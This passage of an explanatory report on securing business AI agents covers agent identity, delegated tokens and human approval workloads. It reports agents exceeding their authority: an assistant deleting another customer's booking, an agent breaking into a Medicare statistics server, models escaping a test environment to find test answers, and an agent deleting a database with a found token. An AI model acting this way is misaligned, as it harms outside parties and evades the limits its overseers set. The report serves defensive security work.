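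### A customer's assistant in a gym's booking system

An agent can also cause trouble for a company that never deployed it. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that a person's AI assistant had changed entries in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) issued a notice about the case the next day.

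ASD connects the incident to specification gaming, in which an AI system achieves its stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. The user got the booking they had asked for, but they had not explicitly approved the removal of another customer, who lost a place despite having no dealings with the assistant.

The gym could not have prevented this with an acceptable-use policy or an approval committee, because those govern a company's own staff and systems. It needed protection in the booking software. Many websites show customers only the choices they are entitled to, but an agent might send a request that no button on the page offers, and the server then has to reject it. ASD doesn't explain which weakness the assistant used, but it advises businesses with online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. It also warns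 that agents may find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and on a large scale.

### The Medicare breach and other laboratory tests

Several of the most widely reported breaches of 2026 happened while AI developers were training or testing models. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in parliament.

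OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server of the Medicare statistics site, run by the agency Services Australia, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

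Nobody at OpenAI stopped the agent during the run. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for public tips. Staff there first saw the message the following afternoon. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. He also quotes security researcher Ax Sharma, who says that if a leading laboratory can't see its agent probing someone else's system as it happens, other companies should assume that they can't either unless they monitor agents specifically.

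In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation". TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar breaches that summer, including some at other developers. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' live systems. In August Meta reported that one of its models had breached an outside company during a cybersecurity test.

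These breaches affected real organisations, but they are weaker evidence about agents in ordinary companies. A cybersecurity test may ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses, a task that a finance department would not give its invoice agent. The model may also lack protections that customers get. Information Age describes the Medicare agent as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The controls that failed were in the developer's test environment, so the incidents show little about access reviews or approval steps in a business.

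The Medicare case is the closest to office work, because an analyst might give an agent the same research task. It suggests that a company can't judge an agent's risk from its assignment alone. Collecting figures on public spending sounds like a job for an AI tool, but an agent with open internet access and the skill to break into a server can do much more than read.

### The cases compared

The table separates the person or company that gave an agent its task from whoever controlled the system the agent changed. The last column is partly inference because some published accounts leave out technical details.

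| Case and setting | What acted | On whose authority | Which control was missing | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, business deployment | A coding agent | PocketOS assigned a staging task; the agent used a token meant for web domains | A token limited to its purpose; a delay on deletions through the API | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach; a separate recent backup would have limited the harm |
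| Meta, business deployment | An agent posted advice; an employee acted on it | An engineer asked for analysis only; the employee used their own access | Enforced approval before posting; an effective check on the employee's change | A second engineer's review of the change |
| Binance, attack on a business | Thieves, partly through an internal AI tool | None; they used hijacked computers and stolen credentials | Unclear for the AI tool; the signing service accepted the thieves' script | Independent approval of large transfers; a cap on total withdrawals would have limited the loss |
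| Gym booking, personal use | A customer's AI assistant | The customer asked for a booking; the gym had not allowed the changes | Booking rules that the server enforced; approval by the user | A server that refused early bookings and changes to other customers' entries |
| Medicare, laboratory training and evaluation | An OpenAI agent | OpenAI assigned research; Services Australia had allowed only public use | Limits on the agent's internet access; live monitoring; a secure server | Confining the agent to approved websites, or repairing the flaw in the server |

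In the PocketOS, gym and Medicare incidents, someone had legitimately given the agent a task, but the agent went beyond it in a system whose owner had not agreed to the action or did not know it was possible. Wording the request more carefully would not have been enough to prevent this, because the access tokens and servers lacked the necessary limits.

### Are these just ordinary access failures?

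Many engineers would blame PocketOS's loss on poor security and regard the AI agent as incidental, as The Daily WTF argues at length. PocketOS left a powerful key where an agent or a junior developer could find it. It kept both its live data and its recent backups with one provider, although it had evidently once kept a backup elsewhere. It also did not read the documentation for either feature. Any careless person or faulty script could have exposed the same weaknesses.

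A thread on Railway's support forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), strengthens this argument. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as documented. The API was therefore dangerous before PocketOS's agent used it, regardless of what sent the earlier command. The Binance case also supports the objection, since the attackers would have been dangerous without any AI.

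The reply is that PocketOS's agent did more than find an exposed key. It was working in staging and had no instruction to delete anything, yet it found a token elsewhere and used it for a purpose nobody had intended. Abdelwahab argues that an agent's actions are less closely tied to its instructions than a person's are. This argument helps Railway because it draws attention away from the API, but Abdelwahab also admits that the API and the token process needed fixing. Crane, who mainly blames Railway and Cursor, describes the agent's behaviour in the same way.

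The agent at PocketOS also kept going after meeting an obstacle that would normally have stopped a fixed program. The Medicare agent did much the same when it failed at one government body and moved on to another. Companies have long benefited from scripts halting at a failed login, though they didn't list this as a control. A failed login doesn't reliably stop agents like these, so the company has to consider what else the agent could reach from where it is.

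A developer who finds a token in an unrelated file usually has some idea of whose it is and whom to ask, and would probably hesitate before using it to delete a disk. Some might still go ahead, since developers under pressure do borrow credentials they shouldn't, but an employer can discipline them for it. The agent finished the deletion in nine seconds, which left no time for a colleague to notice.

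The reply is much weaker for Meta and Binance. Meta's agent chose to post without approval, but a colleague could have given the same bad advice, and an employee made the harmful change. At Binance, the attackers chose the route. The clearest examples of searching for a way around an obstacle are PocketOS, the Medicare breach and probably the gym case.

The objection is largely right about what a company should fix. Narrowly scoped tokens, separate backups and servers that enforce their own rules are established security practice, and they would have prevented or reduced most of the damage described here. The reply is more relevant to how urgent those fixes are. A company may have left a token with excessive permissions in an old file for years because nobody was likely to look for it, but that is no longer a good reason once an agent can search the same files.

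Crane wants providers to demand a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person, before they delete anything important. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because cloud providers generally treat a valid credential as enough evidence that the customer intends the action. That inference is sound when a person enters the command or writes the script, but at PocketOS an agent used a valid credential to make a deletion that no person intended. Railway's 48-hour delay handles such deletions without asking anyone to confirm them, though it works only for actions that a provider can postpone. A bank transfer or an email to a customer may need approval beforehand, or faster monitoring than a person can provide.

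### Why these incidents can't give a rate

A company cannot work out from publicised incidents how often agents do damage. That would require a count of harmful runs and a count of all runs, and neither exists for business agents in general. The OpenAI review that identified the Medicare breach covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Even a hundred such breaches in a billion runs would be a rate of only one in ten million. But reviewers can count only the breaches they recognise, and agents in training do different work from agents in a company.

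The known cases also became public for unusual reasons. Crane wanted attention and invited reporters to contact him. The Information learned about Meta's incident from internal documents. Binance could hardly have hidden a $6.3 billion loss. A company has little reason to disclose that its agent deleted a table if staff restored it within hours.

Publicity can also exaggerate AI's role in an incident. Engadget reports that a 13-hour Amazon Web Services outage involved the company's coding agent, Kiro, but adds that Kiro's involvement was apparently coincidental. A list of outages reported to involve an agent would still include this one.

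Surveys capture incidents that never make the news, but they don't show how often incidents happen either. ITPro cites research by SailPoint, a company that sells identity-security software, in which 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems. A firm could give that answer whether this happened once in a million runs or every day.

A company can estimate how often its own agents go wrong if it logs every run and records both the attempts that a limit blocked and those that caused harm. To find out whether an agent is riskier than the staff who previously did the work, it would need comparable records of the staff's mistakes, which few companies are likely to have.

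## How should an agent be identified and given access?

To count how often its agents make mistakes, a company has to know which log entries came from agents and which came from people. Whether it can tell them apart depends on the identity each agent uses in the company's systems. That identity also affects how much the agent can access and what the company can switch off when something goes wrong.

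### Three ways to let an agent in

Suppose the invoice assistant has to enter payments in the finance system. The quickest way is to give it the clerk's login, so that the system treats everything the assistant does as the clerk's work. This is impersonation, which the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes as having another party's rights within some context and being indistinguishable from that party there.

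The company could also use a shared service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Several agents and scripts log in to it with the same password or key. Finally, the agent could have a unique identity, and the clerk could delegate part of her authority to it. The records then name both the clerk and the agent.

| Arrangement | What the log records for a payment | What the company can revoke |
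|---|---|---|
| The clerk's login | The clerk entered it, whether she or the agent did | The clerk's login, which also stops her from working |
| A shared service account | "finance-automation" entered it, with no sign of which agent or for whom | The shared password or key, which stops every program that uses it |
| Its own identity with delegated authority | The invoice agent entered it for the clerk | The agent as a whole, its authority from this clerk, or a single task |

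Impersonation is practical because the clerk's permissions are already set up in the finance system, nobody has to create an account, and some older software accepts only human users. The agent doesn't need all of the clerk's access, since the standard allows limits on scope, time or number of uses. Narrow limits reduce the damage an agent can do in the clerk's name, but an auditor still can't tell whether the clerk or the agent took a given action.

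Many agents get access through OAuth, which falls partway between a borrowed login and delegation. OAuth is the standard behind the "allow" button that appears when an app asks to read someone's email or files. When an employee clicks it, the service gives the app an access token, a credential with a defined scope, and the app never sees the password. The company can cancel the token without locking the employee out. However, Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that logs of these agents' activity often show only the employee. The grants also last until someone revokes them, so an agent may keep its access after its creator changes jobs.

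Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that an agent should never impersonate a user or an ordinary service, and should work only under a user's delegation. Delegation is harder to arrange when an email triggers the invoice agent at night and no clerk has signed in, so a finance manager would have to grant authority in advance. The token exchange standard allows for this with a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access tokens while the user is away. A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token because it lasts longer, so a company would want to issue few of them and make a named manager responsible for each.

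Naming both parties also reduces privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service can establish that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. She worries mainly about personal agents, whose requests could reveal a medical condition or a job search. Inside a company, the finance system needs the clerk's name, but a supplier's ordering site probably doesn't, so the token sent to the supplier can carry a pseudonym.

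### How a delegated token works

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay one bill. Under the standard, the exchange could run as follows:

1. The clerk signs in. The company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the agent's program a token that represents her.
2. The program proves its own identity and receives a token that represents the agent.
3. The program sends both tokens to the server and asks for a new one, to use at the payment system and only for creating payments.
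4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that company policy lets this agent act for this clerk. The clerk's token can include a field called `may_act`, which names who may act for her.
5. The server issues the new token. The agent presents it with the payment request, and the payment system checks it, decides on the request and logs both names.

The new token might contain this:

```json
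{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "finance-clerk",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "create-payment",
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The `sub` (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent. The other fields give the token's issuing server, the system it is for, what it permits and when it expires (in seconds since the start of 1970). The server normally signs the token, so the agent can't edit a field without invalidating the token.

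If the program sends only the clerk's token in step 3, the result can only be impersonation, not delegation. Even when it sends both its own token and the clerk's, the server's settings determine whether the new token names both parties. A company therefore can't assume that using token exchange means its logs will show the agent, and someone has to look at an issued token to check.

The scope is also crude. It is a list of words, so "create-payment" covers a payment of any size to anyone. Limits on the amount and payee have to go in additional fields or in the payment system's record of the task.

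Cancelling the clerk's original token also doesn't automatically cancel the one the agent received for it, because Jones and colleagues treat the exchange as a one-time event. Companies reduce the problem by making tokens expire quickly, and one example token in the standard lasts a minute. This helps more against a thief who finds an old token than against an agent that is already misbehaving, since the agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds.

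Step 2 raises the question of how a program proves what it is. An agent can use a password stored in a configuration file, but anyone who can read the file can then pose as the agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), lists the SPIFFE framework as one alternative. SPIFFE gives each running program, or workload, a cryptographic identity. Before issuing the identity, a companion service called SPIRE inspects the program, for example by checking which machine it runs on and which software started it. The identity typically expires within hours, and SPIRE renews it while the program runs, so nobody has to store a permanent key.

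SPIFFE identifies the program but does not check what the model has just read, so an invoice agent that is following a fraudster's hidden instruction still has a valid identity. Flanagan reports that participants at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes these standards, did not always distinguish a piece of software from a particular running copy of it. If a company runs ten copies of its invoice agent under one name, the log also needs a number for each run.

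Vendors may also record delegation differently, so an auditor may have to work out a separate convention for each vendor's logs. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal submitted to the IETF in April, McGuinness (2026) finds that existing standards define the `act` field but provide no consistent way to use it across the main kinds of token, and no agreed way to mark whether an actor is a person, a program or an AI agent.

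### When one agent passes work to another

The invoice agent might ask a second agent to look up a supplier's details. The second agent should receive less authority than the first, such as permission to read one supplier's record for five minutes. Security researchers call this attenuation, and the rule is that authority can only stay the same or shrink at each handover.

Token exchange can record the handover by nesting `act` fields. The outermost field identifies the current actor, and the inner ones identify earlier actors. But the standard requires the receiving system to base its decision only on the subject, the token's other main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information. If the company distrusts an earlier agent in the chain, the authorisation server has to refuse the exchange, because the payment system is not allowed to take that agent into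 account. The standard also doesn't require each new token to be narrower in scope than the last, which is left to the server's policy.

Other designs enforce the shrinking mathematically. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes a system built on macaroons, which are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions. The issuing service computes a signature s₀ = H(k, t) from its secret key k and the token's text t, where H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. To add a restriction r₁, such as "this supplier only", the holder computes s₁ = H(s₀, r₁) and passes on s₁ without s₀. The service knows k, so it can repeat the whole calculation to check the signature. The next agent can add a restriction r₂ in the same way, but it can't remove r₁, because that would require s₀, which it can't recover from s₁.

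Ibrahim and Li object to relying on tokens alone, because a token's contents can't change once a server has issued it. They would treat a delegation as a set of conditions to check at each request. For instance, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent operates inside the company network. They prove that their scheme preserves a company's existing rules and measure its speed on large artificial models of a company's permissions. The measurements are good evidence that the checks are practical to run, but they don't show that managers will write sensible conditions.

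Attenuation also limits the authority passed on in each handover, but not the total across handovers. An agent with a £5,000 limit could give three others a £5,000 limit each. None of the three has a higher limit than the first agent, yet together they can pay £15,000. Preventing this requires a shared budget for all the agents and something outside them to track their spending.

### One payment, three permissions

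A delegated payment should go through only if the clerk's rights, the agent's rights and the permissions granted for the task all allow it (*clerk ∩ agent ∩ task*).

Suppose the clerk may pay up to £10,000. The agent may pay up to £5,000, whoever it is working for. The task allows one payment of £3,200 to a supplier called Harlow Paper, at the bank account on file. Only that payment falls within all three limits. A hidden instruction in an invoice might lead the agent to attempt any of the first five payments below. The last payment involves no hidden instruction.

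| What the agent attempts | Clerk's rights | Agent's rights | Task's grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12,000 to Harlow Paper | No | No | No | Blocked |
| £8,000 to Harlow Paper | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| £4,500 to another supplier | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| £3,200 to a new account named in the invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| A second £3,200 to Harlow Paper | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
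| £3,200 to Harlow Paper for goods it never delivered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid |

Most of the protection comes from the task's grant. Without it, the agent could repeatedly send up to £5,000 to any account. In the grant, "Harlow Paper" has to mean an account number in a list that the agent can't edit, because a fraudster can print any name on an invoice. "One payment" works only if the payment system records that the agent has used the grant, because a token containing those words is just as valid the second time.

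An invoice for undelivered goods gets through because the company authorised the payment. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies false data, including payment values supplied by an attacker, separately from prompt injection. A filter for hidden instructions would not flag such an invoice. Access control can establish whether the agent may make a payment, but a person or system has to compare the bill with a record of what arrived to establish whether the company owes the money.

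The result is worse if the company's software bases the grant on the invoice, because the fraudster then chooses the amount and the account, and all three permissions allow them. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may grant authority. Under that distinction, the agent can read the invoice to learn that a bill is due, but the software should take the permitted amount from the purchase order and the account from the supplier list.

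### The confused deputy

A shared agent can also reveal data to people who have no right to see it. Suppose a personnel agent can read every salary in the company because managers in all departments use it. A junior employee who isn't allowed to see salaries asks it for a chart of pay by team. The agent's own access is valid, so it opens the file and gives him the figures. The agent has acted as a confused deputy, as Binance's AI tool may have done, though here nobody had to steal a password. If the system had checked the employee's rights as well as the agent's, it would have refused to open the file.

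*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the same problem. An attacker who sends a malicious invoice has no rights in the finance system, but if the agent follows an instruction hidden in the invoice, the attacker in effect uses the clerk's rights. Limiting the agent to the rights it shares with the clerk isn't enough to stop this, because both can make an ordinary payment, so the permissions granted for the task have to exclude such a payment.

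Surapani and colleagues conclude that systems should check an agent's permission each time it uses a software tool, rather than once at login. This is an old principle called complete mediation. It matters more for agents because an agent picks its actions after login, partly based on text that strangers wrote, so a check at login can't approve or refuse a particular payment.

Circumstances also change during a run. The clerk might authorise a payment at 10:00, a colleague might put the supplier on hold at 10:02, and the agent might send the money at 10:03. The payment would pass a check at the start of the run but fail one at 10:03. Zhou and Zhang give further examples. A second agent may carry on after the first has changed its plan, a saved copy of a document may survive after the agent loses access to the original, and an agent that receives no confirmation may repeat an action that had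 already succeeded. In the last case, an invoice agent would pay the same bill twice.

Where the check happens matters as much as when. If the surrounding program checks only calls to its own payment function, an agent that can also run commands or control a browser might reach the bank by another route. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey therefore intercept the browser's requests or confine the process in which a software tool runs. A check inside the payment system would cover every route if that system could identify the requester.

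None of this requires a person to approve each step. Software can check thousands of requests a day against their limits, which leaves human approval for the cases that a rule can't settle.

### Least privilege for an agent with unpredictable steps

Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access it needs, is simple to specify for a payroll script because a developer can read the code and list the files it opens. Booth and colleagues ask in their concept paper how a company can apply the rule to an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

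One difficulty is that the minimum access an agent needs depends on its plan. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that must prepare a report from confidential records. It could process the records on the company's own machines or send them to an outside service, and only the second plan needs permission to disclose them. Granting access for every plan the agent might choose makes the grant broad, but granting access for just one may leave the agent stuck if a file is missing.

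Researchers have tried to match an agent's permissions to its plan. MiniScope, one system in the survey, selects permissions that cover the plan an agent proposes. Another, Prudentia, instead gives the agent the company's policies while it plans, so that it can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. Both require a reasonably complete plan, but an agent often discovers what it needs only after it has started.

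Another approach is to start with narrow access and widen it when necessary. A system called Progent checks each call against a policy and requires approval before the policy can expand. Another, Conseca, writes a policy for each task using only sources the company has marked as trusted, so an outside email can't influence it. This works well for the invoice agent, because the purchase order already exists when the bill arrives, but less well for open-ended research, where few of the sources will be on a trusted list.

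Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform, and would instead limit the resources it can reach. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. The company can reuse its existing access rules for documents, which saves much work. But an agent can still do harm within a permitted resource, such as by deleting all the proposals, so a company would have to treat deletion separately.

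An agent can also request an operation without ever holding the credential for it. In a design called SUDP, a separate custodian keeps the credentials. The user approves a standardised description of the operation, and the custodian carries out the operation that matches it. If such a custodian had held Railway's credentials, PocketOS's agent would have had no token to find. However, the user has to be available and understand the description.

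Zhou and Zhang compare the assumptions behind each of these mechanisms, many of which are demanding. Rules that software extracts from a policy document are only as good as the extraction. Some systems use a language model to choose the scope of a token, so an error by that model can produce a grant that is too wide, even if the token's limits are securely enforced. Zhou and Zhang also want researchers to test what an agent could have done, in addition to what it did. A test of behaviour alone would give a perfect score to an agent that behaved perfectly in a thousand trial runs while holding a token that can delete the company's database.

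Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified two main gaps: enforcement while the agent is running and limits on aggregation. Aggregation is the problem Kurtz and Krawiecka described, in which permitted steps add up to a result nobody approved. For example, a personnel agent may be allowed to report each team's headcount and total pay. If a team has one member, those two figures reveal that person's salary. Booth and colleagues raise a similar question about data an agent combines from several sources.

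A system called Bounded Agents partly addresses this by keeping a history of the session and a budget, and rejecting combinations of actions that the company has prohibited. Somebody still has to think of those combinations in advance. The system's guarantee also assumes that it considers requests one at a time, which may be difficult in a company where hundreds of agents work at once.

### Where NIST's project stands

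The concept paper came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds sample security systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. The centre accepted comments on the paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Besides SPIFFE and OAuth, the paper proposes the SCIM standard for creating, updating and removing agents' identities across many systems, and the NGAC standard for detailed access rules. The planned work covers agents inside an organisation but not those from untrusted outsiders, such as the assistant that changed the gym's bookings.

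The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session on 10 November. In *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, the OpenID Foundation asks for guidance that points to practical standards instead of detailed mandates, arguing that teams cut corners when security is too burdensome. Kotz's summary of comments to NIST from two industry coalitions emphasises records that separate what a person intended from what an agent did.

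NIST has begun to publish its own conclusions. Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), the first post in a series on agent identity, appeared in August and draws on the comments. In it, NIST says many of the challenges have troubled identity management for decades and warns against returning to outdated practices for the sake of speed. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, a subject included in the concept paper's plans. The second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

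The demonstration is not yet available. Galluzzo's announcement describes it as "planned", and the centre's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, as in the OCC's framework), asks for feedback on whether a demonstration is the right output. A company that needs to connect an agent to its finance system this winter can use the existing standards but will have to work out how they fit together.

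### What companies actually do

Four surveys from the past 15 months, each paid for by a security vendor, asked companies how their agents gain access. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, ran three, and the sponsor of each helped write the questions. The consultancy Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran the fourth.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Answers about access |
|---|---|---|
| Strata Identity | 285 IT and security professionals, September and October 2025 | 44% use or plan to use static API keys for agents; 28% can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all environments |
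| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 52% use workload identities, 43% shared service accounts and 31% human identities; 68% can't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's |
| Token Security | 418 responses, January 2026 | When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require human approval, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically |
| Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees, reported September 2026 | 54.5% require and enforce a unique identity for every agent; 32.2% require one without enforcing it consistently; 3% say agents share or inherit credentials |

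The 3% in the last row seems to contradict the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the release on the Aembit survey, in which 43% rely on shared accounts. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Aembit's percentages add up to 126, so respondents could give more than one answer, and a company with a single shared account could be included in the 43%. EMA asked about the general rule, and a company whose general rule is unique identities can still have exceptions. EMA also surveyed only large organisations, which are more likely to have staff to manage identities.

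The 44% in the Cloud Security Alliance's (2026) release on the Strata survey includes companies that only plan to use static keys, so it can't show how many use them now. All four surveys record what respondents believe about their systems, and those beliefs may be too favourable. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% of respondents in EMA's survey were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege. Only 34.2% checked an agent's authority at the moment it acted.

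That article's headline also suggests more damage than the survey found. TechInformed gives the wording as an agent acting "outside its intended scope or authorized access". The 65% combines the 29% of organisations where this had a measurable impact with the 36% that caught a near miss before it caused material harm. An agent that opened one unnecessary folder might count towards the total, depending on how the respondent understood "scope".

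Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their pilot projects with agents, and that many of these projects left behind working credentials. An attacker can use those credentials even if the agent never runs again.

Markovic's figures come from software that the security company Nudge Security runs in its customers' systems, so they reflect what is connected rather than what staff believe is connected. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. Employees had often built these agents themselves inside a sales database or a project tracker. When such an agent runs on its creator's access, the company's identity system has no new account to list, so the periodic access review will miss it. Nudge's customers may not be typical, and its report doesn't state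 how many agents use an employee's access.

The Paypers reports that in the Token Security survey, run by the Cloud Security Alliance, companies were more than three times as likely to ask a person as to block the action automatically when an agent exceeded its scope. If the company in the invoice example asked a person, a request to pay £4,500 to another supplier would go to the clerk instead of failing. Her approval would widen the agent's permissions, so the limits on the agent depend on how carefully she checks the request.

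## How can people supervise an agent that acts faster than they can check?

A clerk who gets three approval requests a day from an agent can open the invoice behind each one. If she gets three hundred, she will probably approve most of them at a glance. How well she supervises the agent therefore depends largely on how often it needs her approval and what she can see when she decides.

### Four levels of human involvement

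The four levels of human involvement in IMDA's framework differ in when the agent must wait for a person. The right-hand column below applies each level to the invoice clerk.

| IMDA's name for the level | When the agent waits for a person | What the clerk needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | Whether this action matches the bill and the purchase order |
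| Agent and human collaborate | Before significant steps, such as any payment; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time | Whether the payment is right, what the agent has done since her last approval and what it plans to do next |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Why this request reached her, which earlier steps nobody checked, and whether anyone could undo the payment |
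| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though people may audit its actions afterwards | What the agent did, how that differs from a normal day, and how long she has to reverse it |

The clerk gets fewer requests further down the table, but each one takes more work to judge. If she approves only large payments, the agent may have taken thirty steps since she last looked. Suppose the agent can also update supplier records, and it changed Harlow Paper's bank account number because of a fraudulent email. An hour later, it asks her to approve a £12,000 payment to Harlow Paper. The account number in the request matches the supplier record, so the payment looks correct unless the request also shows that the agent changed the record that morning.

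The right to pause the agent at any time is useful only while someone is watching, and even then a clerk has little chance to use it if the agent finishes in a few seconds. IMDA accepts that having people continuously oversee every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

### What it would take to review everything

A hypothetical company runs 40 agents, and each takes 150 consequential actions a day, such as payments, changes to records and emails to customers. That makes 6,000 actions a day, or one every 4.8 seconds over eight hours. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, checking them all takes 200 hours, a full day's work for 25 people.

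The company could instead have software score each action for risk and send only the riskiest 2% to a person. Those 120 actions take four hours to review. Suppose 30 of the day's 6,000 actions are harmful, the software flags 80% of the harmful ones, and reviewers stop 75% of the harmful actions they see. The software flags 24 harmful actions, and reviewers stop 18 of those. Twelve of the 30 still go through, six because the software didn't flag them and six because a reviewer approved them.

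| What people review | Share of harmful actions they stop when they see them | Hours a day | Harmful actions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 75% | 200 | 7.5 |
| Everything | 60% | 200 | 12 |
| The flagged 2% | 75% | 4 | 12 |
| The flagged 2% | 60% | 4 | 15.6 |

Reviewers would probably be less alert if they reviewed everything, because it is hard to keep looking for something that rarely turns up. They would see one harmful action in every 200 requests, or about one every seven hours of work, compared with one in every five requests when they review only flagged actions. If they did stay equally alert, reviewing everything would prevent another 4.5 harmful actions a day, and each would take about 44 more hours of review. But if the share of harmful actions they stopped fell from 75% to 60%, reviewing everything would let through as many as reviewing only the flagged 2%,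 for 50 times the work.

The six actions that the software failed to flag are a separate problem, because more careful reviewers wouldn't catch them. A fraudster who knows that payments over £5,000 go to a person can send a bill for £4,900. A random sample of unflagged actions would show how much the software misses, but only slowly. Reviewers who sampled 60 a day would come across a harmful one about once every 16 days.

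### Why reviewers approve harmful actions

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, may partly explain why an employee at Meta followed an agent's wrong advice. Approval fatigue sets in when requests come so often that people approve them just to get on with their work. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue but not automation bias, because a reviewer who trusts the agent too much may approve even one request a day without reading it.

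Most of the recent evidence comes from people who use coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had switched on "YOLO mode", which allows every action without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the user a command but not how it would affect the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the study looked only at cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often prompts helped people prevent damage.

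People also approve some of the harmful actions they are asked to review. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided case by case whether an agent could go ahead approved 96 of the 238 actions that overreached, or 40%. Reviewers like these would stop 60% of harmful actions, the lower figure in the table above.

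Participants in another group wrote rules for the agent in advance, and the system asked them only about actions that their rules left for them to decide. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40%, because their rules had already settled some of the actions. It's fairer to compare the share of all overreaching actions that each group blocked. In the first randomised sample, that share was 25 percentage points lower for the group with rules than for the group that decided case by case. Only 16 people in that sample had written rules, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. A company's security staff might well write better rules than volunteers, but the result is a reason not to leave each employee to write their own.

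Some products learn from a user's past approvals and stop asking about similar actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. If the clerk approves forty payments on a busy Friday without reading them, such a product would stop asking her about similar payments.

### Asking less often and showing more

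IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has asked to approve. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments and sending communications. A company that applied this literally would have the clerk approve every £40 bill and every email to a supplier, which is close to the workload it was trying to avoid. In practice it would have to combine the criteria, for example by requiring approval for irreversible payments only above a certain amount.

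The Chinese technology company Tencent varies the approval its coding agent CodeBuddy needs by type of action, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. The agent can read files without asking. It needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, which saves the user many prompts, but one hasty click can then have effects for months. CodeBuddy reduces this risk by asking again when a command of an approved type looks suspicious, such as a routine download with an extra instruction to write a file.

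Singapore's Government Technology Agency found another way to reduce approval requests. It let users run coding agents in a sandbox, a confined environment where the agents can carry out some commands without constantly asking for approval. The confinement limits the damage a bad command can do, so fewer commands need a person's attention.

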